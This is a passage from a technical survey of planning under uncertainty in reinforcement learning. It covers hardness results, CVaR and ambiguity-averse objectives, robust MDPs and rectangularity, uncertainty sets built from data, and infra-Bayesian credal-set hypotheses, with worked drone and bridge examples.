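3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". Suppose an agent sets the variables one at a time, and each of its hypotheses corresponds to one condition. Under that hypothesis, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever as soon as it meets the condition, or 0 forever if it sets every variable without meeting it.

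While the agent is still choosing, it sees only that it hasn't succeeded yet, so its policy amounts to an assignment fixed in advance. Over a long horizon, the policy's value is the share of conditions that the assignment meets. With 100 equally likely conditions, the best value is close to 1 if some assignment meets them all and at most 0.99 if none does. A planner that always came within less than 0.01 of the best value would solve the puzzle. Kosoy reports a bound of the same form, in which it is NP-hard to reduce the error below the order of 1/N, where N is the number of hypotheses.

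If the agent could start again after a failure, the problem would be easy. It would first make every variable true and then, if that failed, make every variable false. Each condition holds in at least one of these cases, so the agent would need at most two attempts.

"A small number" of hypotheses here means few enough to list, not just two or three. With $k$ deterministic hypotheses, each observation rules out any that contradict it and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged, so the agent can have at most $2^k$ beliefs. A planner can work through the 8 beliefs that three hypotheses allow, but not the roughly $10^{30}$ that a hundred allow.

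### Aversion to risk brings the partition back

So far the planner has maximized expected reward, for which only the mixture environment matters. A designer who worries about rare disasters may prefer an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight. One common choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. At the 10% level, it is the average return in the worst 10% of cases. For a return $Z$ and a level $\alpha$,

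$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du,$$

where $\mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)$ is the $u$-quantile of the return, the smallest $z$ for which the probability of $Z\le z$ is at least $u$.

In the A/B example, where A is always worth 0.8 and B has a 0.1 chance of ruin, the CVaR of B's total return at the 10% level is 0, because ruin makes up exactly the worst 10% of cases. The agent therefore takes A, and it does so under every partition, because the distribution of the total return depends only on the mixture environment.

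One can also calculate the expected return under each hypothesis and take the CVaR of those expected values. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that earlier work on aversion to epistemic uncertainty averaged over the randomness within each model in this way. One can instead take the CVaR of the return under each hypothesis and average the results. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines an inner risk measure for aleatoric uncertainty with an outer one for epistemic uncertainty.

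B's score at the 10% level depends on the method and on the partition, while A always scores 0.8:

| Hypotheses about B and their weights | CVaR of the total return | CVaR of the expected returns | Average of the CVaRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is safe" (0.9) and "B leads to ruin" (0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B has a 0.1 chance of ruin (1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B has a 0.2 chance of ruin (0.5) and B has no chance of ruin (0.5) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

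An agent that is averse only to ignorance uses the CVaR of the expected returns. It takes A if the hypotheses are "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", takes B if there is a single hypothesis, and is indifferent if B's chance of ruin is 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. An agent that is averse only to chance averages the CVaRs across hypotheses. It takes B in the first case and A in the other two. Each agent accepts a 10% chance of ruin when the modeller describes it as the kind of uncertainty the agent ignores.

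Splitting a hypothesis into several lowers a policy's CVaR across hypotheses or leaves it unchanged. This CVaR equals the expected return when there is a single hypothesis, and the CVaR of the total return when each hypothesis specifies every outcome in advance. The modeller's choice of partition therefore affects how cautious the agent will be.

Rigter considers it natural for an agent to be indifferent to chance when it will follow the same policy many times, so that good and bad luck average out. Suppose 100 robots all take B. If each has its own 10% chance of ruin, the worst 10% of cases average about 15.5 ruined robots, so B scores 0.84 per robot, which is better than A. If instead B is either safe for all of them or ruins all of them, there is a 10% chance of losing every robot, and B scores 0. But these two fleets have different mixture environments, so a planner that applied CVaR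 to the whole fleet's return would distinguish them without needing a partition.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) shows that an agent averse only to aleatoric uncertainty can be unsafe. In its simulation, an agent drives a car to a target and can take a short route past a hazard it has rarely observed. One agent maximizes CVaR but treats its best estimate of the crash probability as exact, and it drives unsafely until it has observed the hazard enough times. Another maximizes CVaR over a set of plausible probabilities and avoids the short route even before it has seen a crash. Once the crash probability is known, maximizing CVaR alone is enough to make an agent avoid the short route.

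CVaR can also be applied to regret, and it then depends on the partition just as regret does. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) studies how low an algorithm can keep its average regret in the worst cases under the least favorable prior. For a fixed number of states, the paper's upper and lower bounds scale the same way with the horizon, the number of actions and the number of episodes.

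### Smooth ambiguity

Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one from an urn with an unknown mixture, even if they think each color equally likely in both. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji modelled aversion to it in 2005 with a score that lies between an ordinary average and a worst case:

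$$W(\pi)=\varphi^{-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\big[\varphi\big(U(\rho(h),\pi,\gamma)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The function $\varphi$ is increasing, and *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains that the more concave it is, the more the agent dislikes differences in expected utility between hypotheses. If $\varphi$ is linear, the score is the ordinary expected value and the partition doesn't matter. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that some researchers found worst-case planning too pessimistic and that worst-case planning ignores how likely each model is.

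Suppose $\varphi$ is the cube root. If the hypotheses are "B is safe" and "B leads to ruin", B scores $0.9^3=0.73$ and the agent takes A. With the single hypothesis, B scores 0.9 and the agent takes B. If B's chance of ruin is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0, B scores just under 0.9 and the agent still takes it, whereas CVaR across hypotheses gave a tie. The choice also depends on the degree of aversion. If $\varphi$ were the square root, B would score 0.81 under the first pair of hypotheses, and the agent would take B in all three cases.

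*Nonconcave Portfolio Choice under Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) shows that an investor with smooth ambiguity preferences behaves like one who is indifferent to ambiguity but holds a distorted belief about which model is true. An observer who sees only the investor's choices might therefore mistake aversion to ambiguity for a pessimistic prior.

### Planning against bad models and bad luck

Rigter and colleagues built a planner that maximizes the CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which protects the agent against both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They use the fact that CVaR equals the expected return under the worst probabilities an adversary could choose if it can multiply the probability of any history by at most $1/\alpha$. Within this limit, the adversary in a Bayes-adaptive MDP can make bad hypotheses more likely, bad transitions more likely, or both.

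The A/B example shows why the partition makes no difference. At the 10% level, the adversary can raise probabilities by a combined factor of 10, which is enough to make ruin certain under B in all three versions of the example. If the hypothesis "B leads to ruin" has weight 0.1, the adversary can raise that weight to 1. If there is only one hypothesis, and it gives B a 0.1 chance of ruin, the adversary can raise that chance to 1. If two equally weighted hypotheses put B's chance of ruin at 0.2 and 0, the adversary can double the weight of the first, from 0.5 to 1, and multiply the 0.2 by 5.

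The planning algorithm, RA-BAMCP, searches for the best policy in a game against this adversary by building a tree of many simulated futures. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary shifts the probabilities of the next states, and the algorithm then draws a state and updates the belief and the remaining budget. Because the adversary has infinitely many possible shifts, the algorithm adds them gradually, using the results so far to estimate which new shift would hurt the agent most.

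Rigter and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small problems. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and can place up to six bets. The chance of winning is unknown but averages 91%. In a navigation task, a car crosses a network of roads with unknown travel times. The table compares planners that maximize CVaR at the 20% level with BAMCP, which maximizes the expected return:

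| Planner | Betting: worst 20% | Betting: average | Driving: worst 20% | Driving: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 20.1 | 46.8 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| CVaR planning with the prior's average probabilities | 19.3 | 39.9 | 20.4 | 36.6 |
| CVaR policy gradient | 19.9 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 49.7 |
| BAMCP | 17.1 | 59.4 | 21.5 | 50.2 |

RA-BAMCP clearly did best in the worst 20% of drives, but its average was lower. In the betting game, the differences between the three risk-averse planners were within the margin of error.

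At the 3% level, RA-BAMCP almost stopped betting and kept its 10 units. The planner that used average probabilities scored 0 at that level because it underestimated the chance of repeated losses. If every bet has a known 91% chance of winning, the agent loses six in a row about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, which includes the possibility that the agent nearly always loses, the chance is 1.9%.

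RA-BAMCP has to recompute the belief throughout the search tree, which rules out complicated priors, and the number of belief states grows exponentially with the horizon. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) examines the limits of the CVaR decomposition that the game extends. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) improves a policy step by step instead of searching a tree, and proves a convergence rate for this method.

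### Caution that fades with experience

Other recent algorithms apply aversion at each step, and only to ignorance. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, replace the expected value of the next state with a quantile of that value under the posterior:

$$V(s)=\max_a\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\rho^\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]\big)\big\},$$

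where $\rho^\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile over the unknown transition probabilities $P$. For the drone with counts of 7 and 3, the 10% quantile of the chance of a full battery is 0.51, the mean is 0.70 and the 90% quantile is 0.87. A low quantile therefore makes the agent cautious and a high one makes it optimistic. With counts of 70 and 30, the 10% quantile rises to 0.64. Song and colleagues prove that the adjustment shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. A hazard whose probability the agent already knows gets no adjustment at all.

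Song and colleagues' algorithm starts with a low quantile, when the agent knows least, and later raises it, especially for actions the agent has seldom tried. UCRL2, by contrast, is most optimistic at the start. Song and colleagues argue that early caution protects the agent while its estimates are unreliable, but that permanent caution would stop it from learning the best policy. They prove that their algorithm's Bayesian regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CVaR over the posterior instead of a quantile, and its cautious values also approach the ordinary ones as data accumulate. Song and colleagues object that that paper's regret analysis relies on an exploration bonus that is largest when the agent has the least data, so the agent may not be cautious when it most needs to be.

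Step-by-step caution treats the unknown probabilities as if they were redrawn at each step. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes such resampled probabilities from ones that stay fixed. Caution applied at each step can be much stricter than caution applied to the whole route. Suppose a drone must pass under 100 different power lines, with a separate Beta(1, 99) belief about the risk at each. The 10% quantile of its chance of surviving one line is 97.7%. Using that value for every line gives a 10% chance of surviving the whole route, as if all 100 lines were unusually dangerous. The 10% quantile for the route as a whole is 32%.

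An agent's tolerance for ambiguity can also depend on what it believes. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the belief part of the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, and includes smooth ambiguity among its objectives. In one example, the agent plans for nearly the worst case when it has little confidence, and its objective approaches ordinary expected value as its confidence grows.

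### A good prior instead of a regret bound

The two-button panel has a Bayes-optimal policy but no useful regret bound. In a 2018 discussion with Kosoy, Jessica Taylor took the view that designers should therefore give up on regret bounds. Neither arrangement of the buttons is absurd, so a theory shouldn't exclude one just to make a regret bound provable. Taylor preferred an agent that maximizes expected utility under a fixed, well-chosen prior, and considered guarantees in the limit suitable for bounded optimization problems but not for steering a civilization.

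Kosoy agreed that one could aim for Bayes-optimality alone, but expected this to be a mistake. One reason was Kosoy's suspicion that computationally efficient agents can approach Bayes-optimality only for certain learnable priors. The later hardness result supports this suspicion, but it doesn't make regret bounds attainable, since a prior with traps may still not be learnable.

Kosoy's other reason was that a good average over many possible worlds doesn't explain why intelligent agents do well in this one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, but they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligence comes with some guarantee for individual environments.

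Taylor replied that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, so it could have produced an agent with a suitable prior but no general guarantee. The two came to agree that an explanation is still needed for why any simple prior does well in our universe. An agent with unlimited computing power could start with a prior that favors simple laws of physics, but no similar argument is known for agents with limited computing power. Taylor conceded that the right prior is hard to specify directly and thought learning theory might help people choose one, but did not expect it to produce an algorithm that people would trust with big decisions.

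Kosoy has since described a compromise. The agent's expected utility should have a guaranteed minimum relative to the Bayes-optimal policy's, and this minimum should be close to the best that any fast algorithm can achieve. When there are no traps, the agent should also satisfy a nearly optimal regret bound. Kosoy only speculated about how to build such an agent.

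## Robust MDPs: planning for the worst model in a set

A designer who cannot justify any prior can list the models that might be true and choose the policy that does best in the worst of them. Researchers call such a list an uncertainty set, and an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities in place of exact ones a robust MDP. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set, the robust value of a policy is its value in the worst model:

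$$U_{\mathcal{P}}(\pi,\gamma)=\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}}U(\mu,\pi,\gamma).$$

The set represents ignorance about the true model, and the expected value inside $U$ averages over chance. Rigter therefore describes robust planning as averse to epistemic uncertainty and neutral towards aleatoric uncertainty.

The choice between actions A and B again depends on the partition. A is worth 0.8 in every model. If the set contains one model in which B is safe and another in which B leads to ruin, B's robust value is 0 and the agent chooses A. The set assigns no weights to its models, so this holds even if the second model has only a one-in-a-million chance of being correct. If the set contains only a model with a 0.1 chance of ruin, B's robust value is 0.9 and the agent chooses B. If it contains one model with a 0.2 chance of ruin and another with no chance of ruin, B's robust value is 0.8 and the agent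 is indifferent.

### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed how to compute a robust policy. Both papers give each action $a$ in each state $s$ its own set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state. The best robust value of each state then satisfies

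$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big\{(1-\gamma)\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')]\Big\}.$$

This is the ordinary Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving MDPs, with a minimum added. One can picture a game in which the agent picks an action and an adversary, usually called nature, picks the distribution that hurts the agent most. A planner solves the equation by repetition:

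1. Guess a value for every state, such as zero.
2. For each action in each state, find the distribution in the set that gives the lowest expected value under the current guess.
3. Give each state the value of the action that does best against these distributions.
4. Repeat from the second step until the values stop changing.

Each round shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so the values converge from any starting guess.

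The second step is easy when the set consists of intervals. In an example from Badings and colleagues, an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first state is the worse one, its probability in the worst case is 0.8. If it is the better one, its probability in the worst case is 0.6 rather than 0.5, because the other state's probability can be at most 0.4 and the two probabilities must sum to 1.

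Suppose a drone with a full battery can make a long flight, which earns 1, or a short flight, which earns 0.75 and always leaves the battery full the next morning. After a long flight, the battery is full the next morning with some probability $p$ between 0.5 and 0.9. If it is low, the drone spends a day charging and earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.9$, a drone that always makes long flights from a full battery has a value of

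$$\frac{0.1}{0.19-0.09p}.$$

That is 0.79 if $p$ is 0.7, but only 0.69 in the worst case, when $p$ is 0.5. Short flights are worth 0.75 in every model, so the robust drone makes short flights.

Nilim and El Ghaoui say that robustness requires practically no extra computation for the sets they recommend. In Iyengar's preliminary tests, though, the robust calculation took a little under twice as long as the ordinary one with 500 states and almost five times as long with 2,000.

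### A fixed model or a changing one

The transition probabilities could stay fixed or change at every step. Nilim and El Ghaoui call these cases stationary and time-varying uncertainty. A fixed but unknown fact, such as the quality of the drone's battery, is stationary, but the robust Bellman equation solves the time-varying problem. The result is still a valid lower bound on the agent's value when the model is fixed, because the time-varying problem includes every fixed model as a special case.

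The bound is exact over an infinite discounted horizon for a policy that always does the same thing in the same state. Iyengar proves this by showing that, with such a policy, changing the transition probabilities between visits to a state cannot make the worst case any worse. Over a finite horizon there can be a gap, but Nilim and El Ghaoui show that with discounting it shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

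With the sets in the robust Bellman equation, learning can't raise the guaranteed value, even when the true model is fixed. The true model may be the worst one in the set, and even an agent told this at the start could get no more than the robust value. But learning can help a great deal when the true model is better than the worst case. If $p$ is really 0.9, long flights are worth 0.92, and a drone that tried them would find this out. The robust drone keeps making short flights and gets 0.75.

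### Rectangularity and the two bridges

The robust Bellman equation relies on rectangularity, the assumption that nature chooses a distribution for each state and action separately, so that no choice limits any other. In Iyengar's proof, this assumption lets the planner split the worst case into a worst next step and a worst future after it. The planner can then summarize the future with one number per state. Without it, nature's choice at one step may rule out some of its later choices, and the split fails.

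Suppose a delivery robot has to cross two bridges. The builder used ten faulty bolts somewhere in them, each of which adds one percentage point to a bridge's chance of collapsing under the robot, but kept no record of where the bolts went. The chances of collapse, $q_1$ and $q_2$, therefore add up to 0.1. The robot survives with probability

$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)=0.9+q_1q_2,$$

which is lowest when all the bolts are in one bridge. The worst-case chance of survival is then 0.90.

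A rectangular set can record only that each bridge's chance of failure lies between 0 and 0.1, so it loses the fact that the bridges share ten faulty bolts in total. Its worst case has ten faulty bolts in each of the two bridges, which lowers the chance of survival to $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. With the shared total kept, the worst case is 0.90. If the robot could take a detour with a known survival chance of 0.85, a planner that kept the shared total would cross the bridges, while a rectangular planner would take the detour. The gap grows with the number of bridges. With ten bridges and the same ten bolts, the worst case is still 0.90 if the total is kept, but 0.35 under the rectangular set.

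Rectangularity can distort even a known probability. Iyengar uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, says whether it is green, and later reveals its color. The chance of red is exactly 1/3. But a rectangular model allows one mix of blue and green when the ball is drawn and another when its color is revealed, even though the urn's contents don't change in between. If the proportion of blue is completely unknown, the model's chance of red can be anything from 1/9 to 1.

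Iyengar considers the assumption reasonable when the sources of uncertainty at different times are independent. For example, traffic delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction. But a data network sends packets through the same node so quickly that the delays may still be the same, and it is then a mistake to treat them as free to change.

### Planning when the unknowns are linked

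The problem becomes much harder when the uncertainty set links the transition probabilities of different states. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard. The best policy may also have to be randomized and depend on past states and actions.

3-SAT again shows where the difficulty comes from. It asks for true-or-false values that meet every condition in a list, where each condition lists required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them matches. Suppose there is one corridor for each condition, with a gate for each of its three variables, and a robot enters a corridor at random. The robot gets a reward if all three gates open. For each variable, nature picks a single number $x$ between 0 and 1 that applies in every corridor. A gate opens with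 probability $1-x$ if the condition requires its variable to be true, and with probability $x$ if it requires false. Nature can hold the expected reward at zero only if every corridor has a gate that never opens, and the numbers then give a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A method that could always compute the worst case could therefore solve 3-SAT. Under rectangularity, the calculation is trivial because nature can close each gate separately.

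Wiesemann and colleagues also studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, under which planning is still tractable for suitable convex sets. Nature chooses the distributions for all the actions in one state together, but still chooses separately for different states. Suppose a drone has two river routes, one of which is on time on 90% of days and the other on 30%, and nobody knows which is which. The best on-time rate that the drone can guarantee depends on what nature may choose:

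| Nature's choice | Best guaranteed rate | How the drone achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| The quality of each route separately | 0.3 | Either route |
| Which route is good, anew each day | 0.6 | Tossing a coin each day |
| Which route is good, once and for all | Close to 0.9 over a long horizon | Trying both and keeping the better one |

An s-rectangular planner assumes that nature can change which route is bad each day but can't make both bad at once. Choosing a route at random helps the drone because nature must pick the bad route before the outcome of that random choice is known. When nature chooses separately for each action, randomizing never helps. S-rectangularity doesn't help the robot on the bridges, because it links the outcomes of actions only within a single state, and the robot reaches the bridges in different states.

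*Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) reports that s-rectangular sets are the only sets tractable in full generality, and identifies many others that are tractable in a weaker sense. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, covers several alternatives that preserve some of the links.

One alternative is the factor model in Goyal and Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes: Beyond Rectangularity*, which makes the transition probabilities a linear function of a few uncertain factors. If wind strength is one factor, the worst-case model can't have calm air at one power line and a storm at the next when both depend on the same wind.

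*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the total error across all states. It shows that such a set is a union of infinitely many rectangular ones. In the bridge example, if at most $b$ of the total risk of 0.1 belongs to the first bridge and at most $0.1-b$ to the second, the problem is rectangular and its worst case is $(1-b)(0.9+b)$. The lowest of these over all $b$ is the correct 0.90. Kumar and colleagues use this structure to develop what they describe as the first algorithms for evaluating a policy against a non-rectangular set, and these did much better than brute force in their tests.

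A third approach, which Rigter calls the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets only a limited number of parameters depart from their estimates. If both bridges are estimated to be sound and only one may be weaker than estimated, the worst case is again 0.90. The planner can also use a finite list of complete models, such as the two possible arrangements of the river routes. This preserves every link between parameters, but Rigter notes that it rules out the usual step-by-step planning and requires far more computation.

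### Sets that shrink with data

A designer can build an uncertainty set from observations. Iyengar, like Nilim and El Ghaoui, recommends including every distribution that is statistically close to the observed frequencies $\hat p$. After $n$ observations of an action in a state, one such set is

$$\Big\{p:\ D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\frac{F^{-1}(\omega)}{2n}\Big\},$$

where $D$ is relative entropy, a measure of how much two distributions differ, $\omega$ is the desired confidence, and $F$ is the chi-squared distribution function with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of possible next states. For large $n$, this set contains the true distribution with a probability of about $\omega$.

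Suppose the drone's battery was full on 70% of the mornings after a long flight. The 95% set then gives the following worst cases:

| Long flights observed | Lowest chance of a full battery in the set | Guaranteed value of long flights | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Short flights |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.74 | Short flights |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.77 | Long flights |

Wiesemann and colleagues state that if the set contains the true model with probability at least $1-\beta$, the robust policy achieves at least its worst-case value with the same confidence. Nilim and El Ghaoui point out that such sets are much easier to build when the transition probabilities stay fixed over time. They therefore assume fixed probabilities when building the set, but let nature vary them when planning, because they can solve that version of the planning problem.

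At that 70% rate, the drone needs a record of about 170 long flights before it prefers them, but a robust drone that starts with little data will never make any. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with an algorithm that explores optimistically, as UCRL2 does, and uses the data to update an interval for each transition probability. Whenever the user stops it, the algorithm returns the policy with the best worst-case performance over the same intervals, along with that policy's guaranteed performance.

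The algorithm treats the prior interval as if it came from earlier observations, at first between 5 and 10 of them. It uses the larger number if the new data agree with the interval and the smaller number if they conflict, so conflicting data get more weight. Suppose the drone starts with an interval from almost 0 to almost 1 for the chance of a full battery. After ten long flights, seven of them followed by a full battery, the interval is 0.35 to 0.85. If the battery then deteriorates and is full after only 10 of the next 100 flights, the interval becomes 0.13 to 0.20, entirely below the old one.

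These intervals do not come with a fixed probability of containing the true value, so Suilen and colleagues also test intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error. With $N$ observations and an accepted error rate of $\delta$, the margin on each side of the estimate is $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2N)}$. At an error rate of 1%, the margin is 0.16 after 100 observations and 0.016 after 10,000. Covering every transition at once requires dividing the error rate among them, which widens each interval slightly. The paper's formula divides the margin instead, which makes the intervals too narrow to support the paper's guarantee for the whole model.

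Suilen and colleagues compared both types of interval with single best estimates and with a version of UCRL2 that also returns worst-case policies. They ran each method 100 times on six problems, including a slippery grid, a simplified aircraft collision problem and a betting game. In every problem, the updating intervals were the first to produce an optimal policy, although the Hoeffding intervals did about as well in some. In a chain of 30 states where a failed step sends the agent back to the start, both types of interval needed about 100 runs through the environment to recover from bad early estimates and find the best policy, while UCRL2 needed more than 100,000.

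The single estimates often overstated how well the policy would perform, while the interval methods were usually conservative, with some exceptions. When the researchers swapped the chain's transition probabilities partway through, only the updating intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change. For this test, the researchers limited how much weight old data could accumulate, which slows convergence but speeds up adaptation.

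The method assumes that the designer knows which transitions are possible and that exploration can restart after a dead end. That suits a simulator better than a real drone, for which a dead end may be a crash.

More data shrinks the uncertainty set but does not reduce the randomness within each model. If $p$ is 0.7, the guaranteed value of long flights rises towards 0.79 as the drone learns, but the battery will still be low after 30% of them. The robust value does not penalize this variation, even if the bad outcome is catastrophic.

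### When caution about chance looks like caution about the model

An agent that maximizes CVaR, the average return in the worst cases, does penalize bad luck. It also solves a robust problem, by the identity that Rigter and colleagues used for their planner. For a return $Z$ and level $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi Z]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\xi\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1,$$

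where $\xi$ is the factor by which an adversary multiplies the probability of each history. To hurt the agent most, the adversary multiplies the worst $\alpha$ share of histories by $1/\alpha$ and gives the rest a probability of zero. The expected return is then the average over that worst share, which is the CVaR.

Chow and colleagues applied this identity to MDPs in 2015. $\xi$ can be written as a product of factors, one for each step, so changing the probability of a history amounts to changing the transition probabilities along it. The CVaR is therefore the expected return under the worst modelling errors within an overall budget. An agent that maximizes CVaR plans as if its transition probabilities might be wrong, even if it knows them exactly.

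The two kinds of caution can lead to the same choice. Suppose survival scores 1 and collapse scores 0. One engineer knows that each of the two bridges has exactly a 5% chance of collapsing, independently of the other, so the robot survives with probability 0.9025. This engineer judges plans by CVaR at the 51.3% level, which is $1-0.0975/0.513=0.81$. A second engineer judges plans by expected score but knows only that each bridge's chance of collapse is at most 10%, so the worst-case expected score is $0.9^2=0.81$. If the robot could instead leave its parcel at a depot before the bridges for a guaranteed score of 0.85, both engineers would choose the depot, and an observer could not tell from that choice which kind of uncertainty each was guarding against.

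If tests showed that each chance is exactly 5%, the second engineer would send the robot over the bridges, because 0.9025 is better than 0.85. The first engineer, who already knew the chances, would still choose the depot.

The adversary behind CVaR is not rectangular, because one budget covers the whole history. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely outcomes. This gives four equally likely histories, and the two highest-cost ones cost 4 and 2. At the 50% level, the adversary can double the probabilities of these two histories so that each happens half the time, which makes the CVaR of the total cost 3. If the planner applies CVaR separately at each step, the adversary gets a new budget each time. It can then double the probability of the worse outcome at each step, which makes the history that costs 4 certain.

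### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Rigter describes the usual objection that robust planning may sacrifice performance in nearly every case to improve a very unlikely one. Rectangularity makes this worse by letting every state and action take its worst value at the same time. But Rigter also cites the argument that passengers and regulators will not be reassured by a self-driving car that typically avoids crashes. They may prefer a slower car designed to avoid catastrophe even in unlikely situations.

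Iyengar measured the trade-off in randomly generated problems with 100 or 200 states, where the agent had to decide when to stop and collect a reward. With 95% confidence sets, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one if the estimated model was right, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. Iyengar attributes the modest loss to the policies differing in only a few critical states. These results come from three preliminary runs. The sets were built from long records of data, so the loss could be larger for an agent with less data.

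One way to reduce the caution is a percentile criterion. The designer puts a prior on the models and maximizes the value $y$ that the policy reaches with a chosen probability:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{h\sim\zeta}\big(U(\rho(h),\pi,\gamma)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose each of the two bridges independently has a 20% probability of being weak, and a weak bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing. The probability that both are weak is only 4%, so with $\varepsilon=0.05$ the criterion excludes that case and the route scores 0.90. A rectangular set built from a separate 95% interval for each bridge includes the case where both are weak, so the route scores 0.81.

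Soft robustness replaces the worst case with a weighted average over the models in the set, or with a mixture of the average and the worst case. The average chance of surviving the bridges is $0.98^2=0.96$. If the designer gives the average and the worst case equal weight, the route scores 0.89, and the robot crosses instead of taking the detour. As the designer gives the average more weight, the robot comes closer to maximizing expected value. Both this method and the percentile criterion require probabilities for the models, which robust planning was meant to avoid.

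Minimizing the maximum regret does not require probabilities over the models. Suppose a drone must make one delivery by either a road route that is on time half the time or a river route whose on-time rate is either 0.9 or 0.3. A worst-case planner takes the road, and its regret is 0.4 if the river's rate is 0.9. A planner that minimizes maximum regret takes the river with probability 2/3. Its regret is about 0.13 in either case, but its worst-case chance of being on time is about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for the worst-case planner.

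A designer who already has a working policy $\pi_B$ can use it as the benchmark:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}}\big\{U(\mu,\pi,\gamma)-U(\mu,\pi_B,\gamma)\big\}.$$

This objective compares both policies in the same model, so uncertainty that affects them equally matters much less. Suppose a drone's launch fails with an unknown probability of up to 0.3. After a successful launch, the current route is on time 80% of the time and a new one 85%. Launch failures affect both routes equally, and the new route's on-time rate is higher by at least 0.035 in every model, so the drone can safely switch without anyone first measuring launch reliability. Comparing the new route's worst-case rate, about 0.6, with the current route's rate if launches never failed, 0.8, would make the new route look worse.

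## Learning with imprecise hypotheses

A robust planner uses a single uncertainty set that its designer chose in advance. An agent can instead start with many sets and learn which of them describe its world. Each set is then a hypothesis that may leave part of the world open, with neither a fixed probability nor a prior for that part.

Economists speak of Knightian uncertainty when nobody has grounds for assigning probabilities. The usual representation is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. For example, "The river route is on time with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9" describes a credal set if the speaker has no view about which values in that range are likelier. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains that one can always assume the set is convex because adding mixtures of its members doesn't change the worst-case value of any decision.

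Kosoy uses two urns of red and black balls to illustrate something a credal set can express but a single prior can't. One urn holds equal numbers of each color, and the other holds an unknown mix. Suppose one bet pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and another pays the same if it is black. Exactly one bet will win, so under any prior their expected payoffs add up to 100 dollars. Yet people usually value each bet below 50 dollars, which is what a bet on the evenly filled urn is worth. A credal set that puts the chance of red between 0.4 and 0.6 gives each bet a worst-case value of 40 dollars.

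### A prior over credal sets

Kosoy and Alex Appel combined credal sets with learning theory in a framework they call infra-Bayesianism. The agent has a prior $\zeta$ over hypotheses, as a Bayesian agent does, but each hypothesis $h$ is a set of environments. The agent judges a policy by its worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\zeta}\Big[\min_{\mu\in h}U(\mu,\pi,\gamma)\Big].$$

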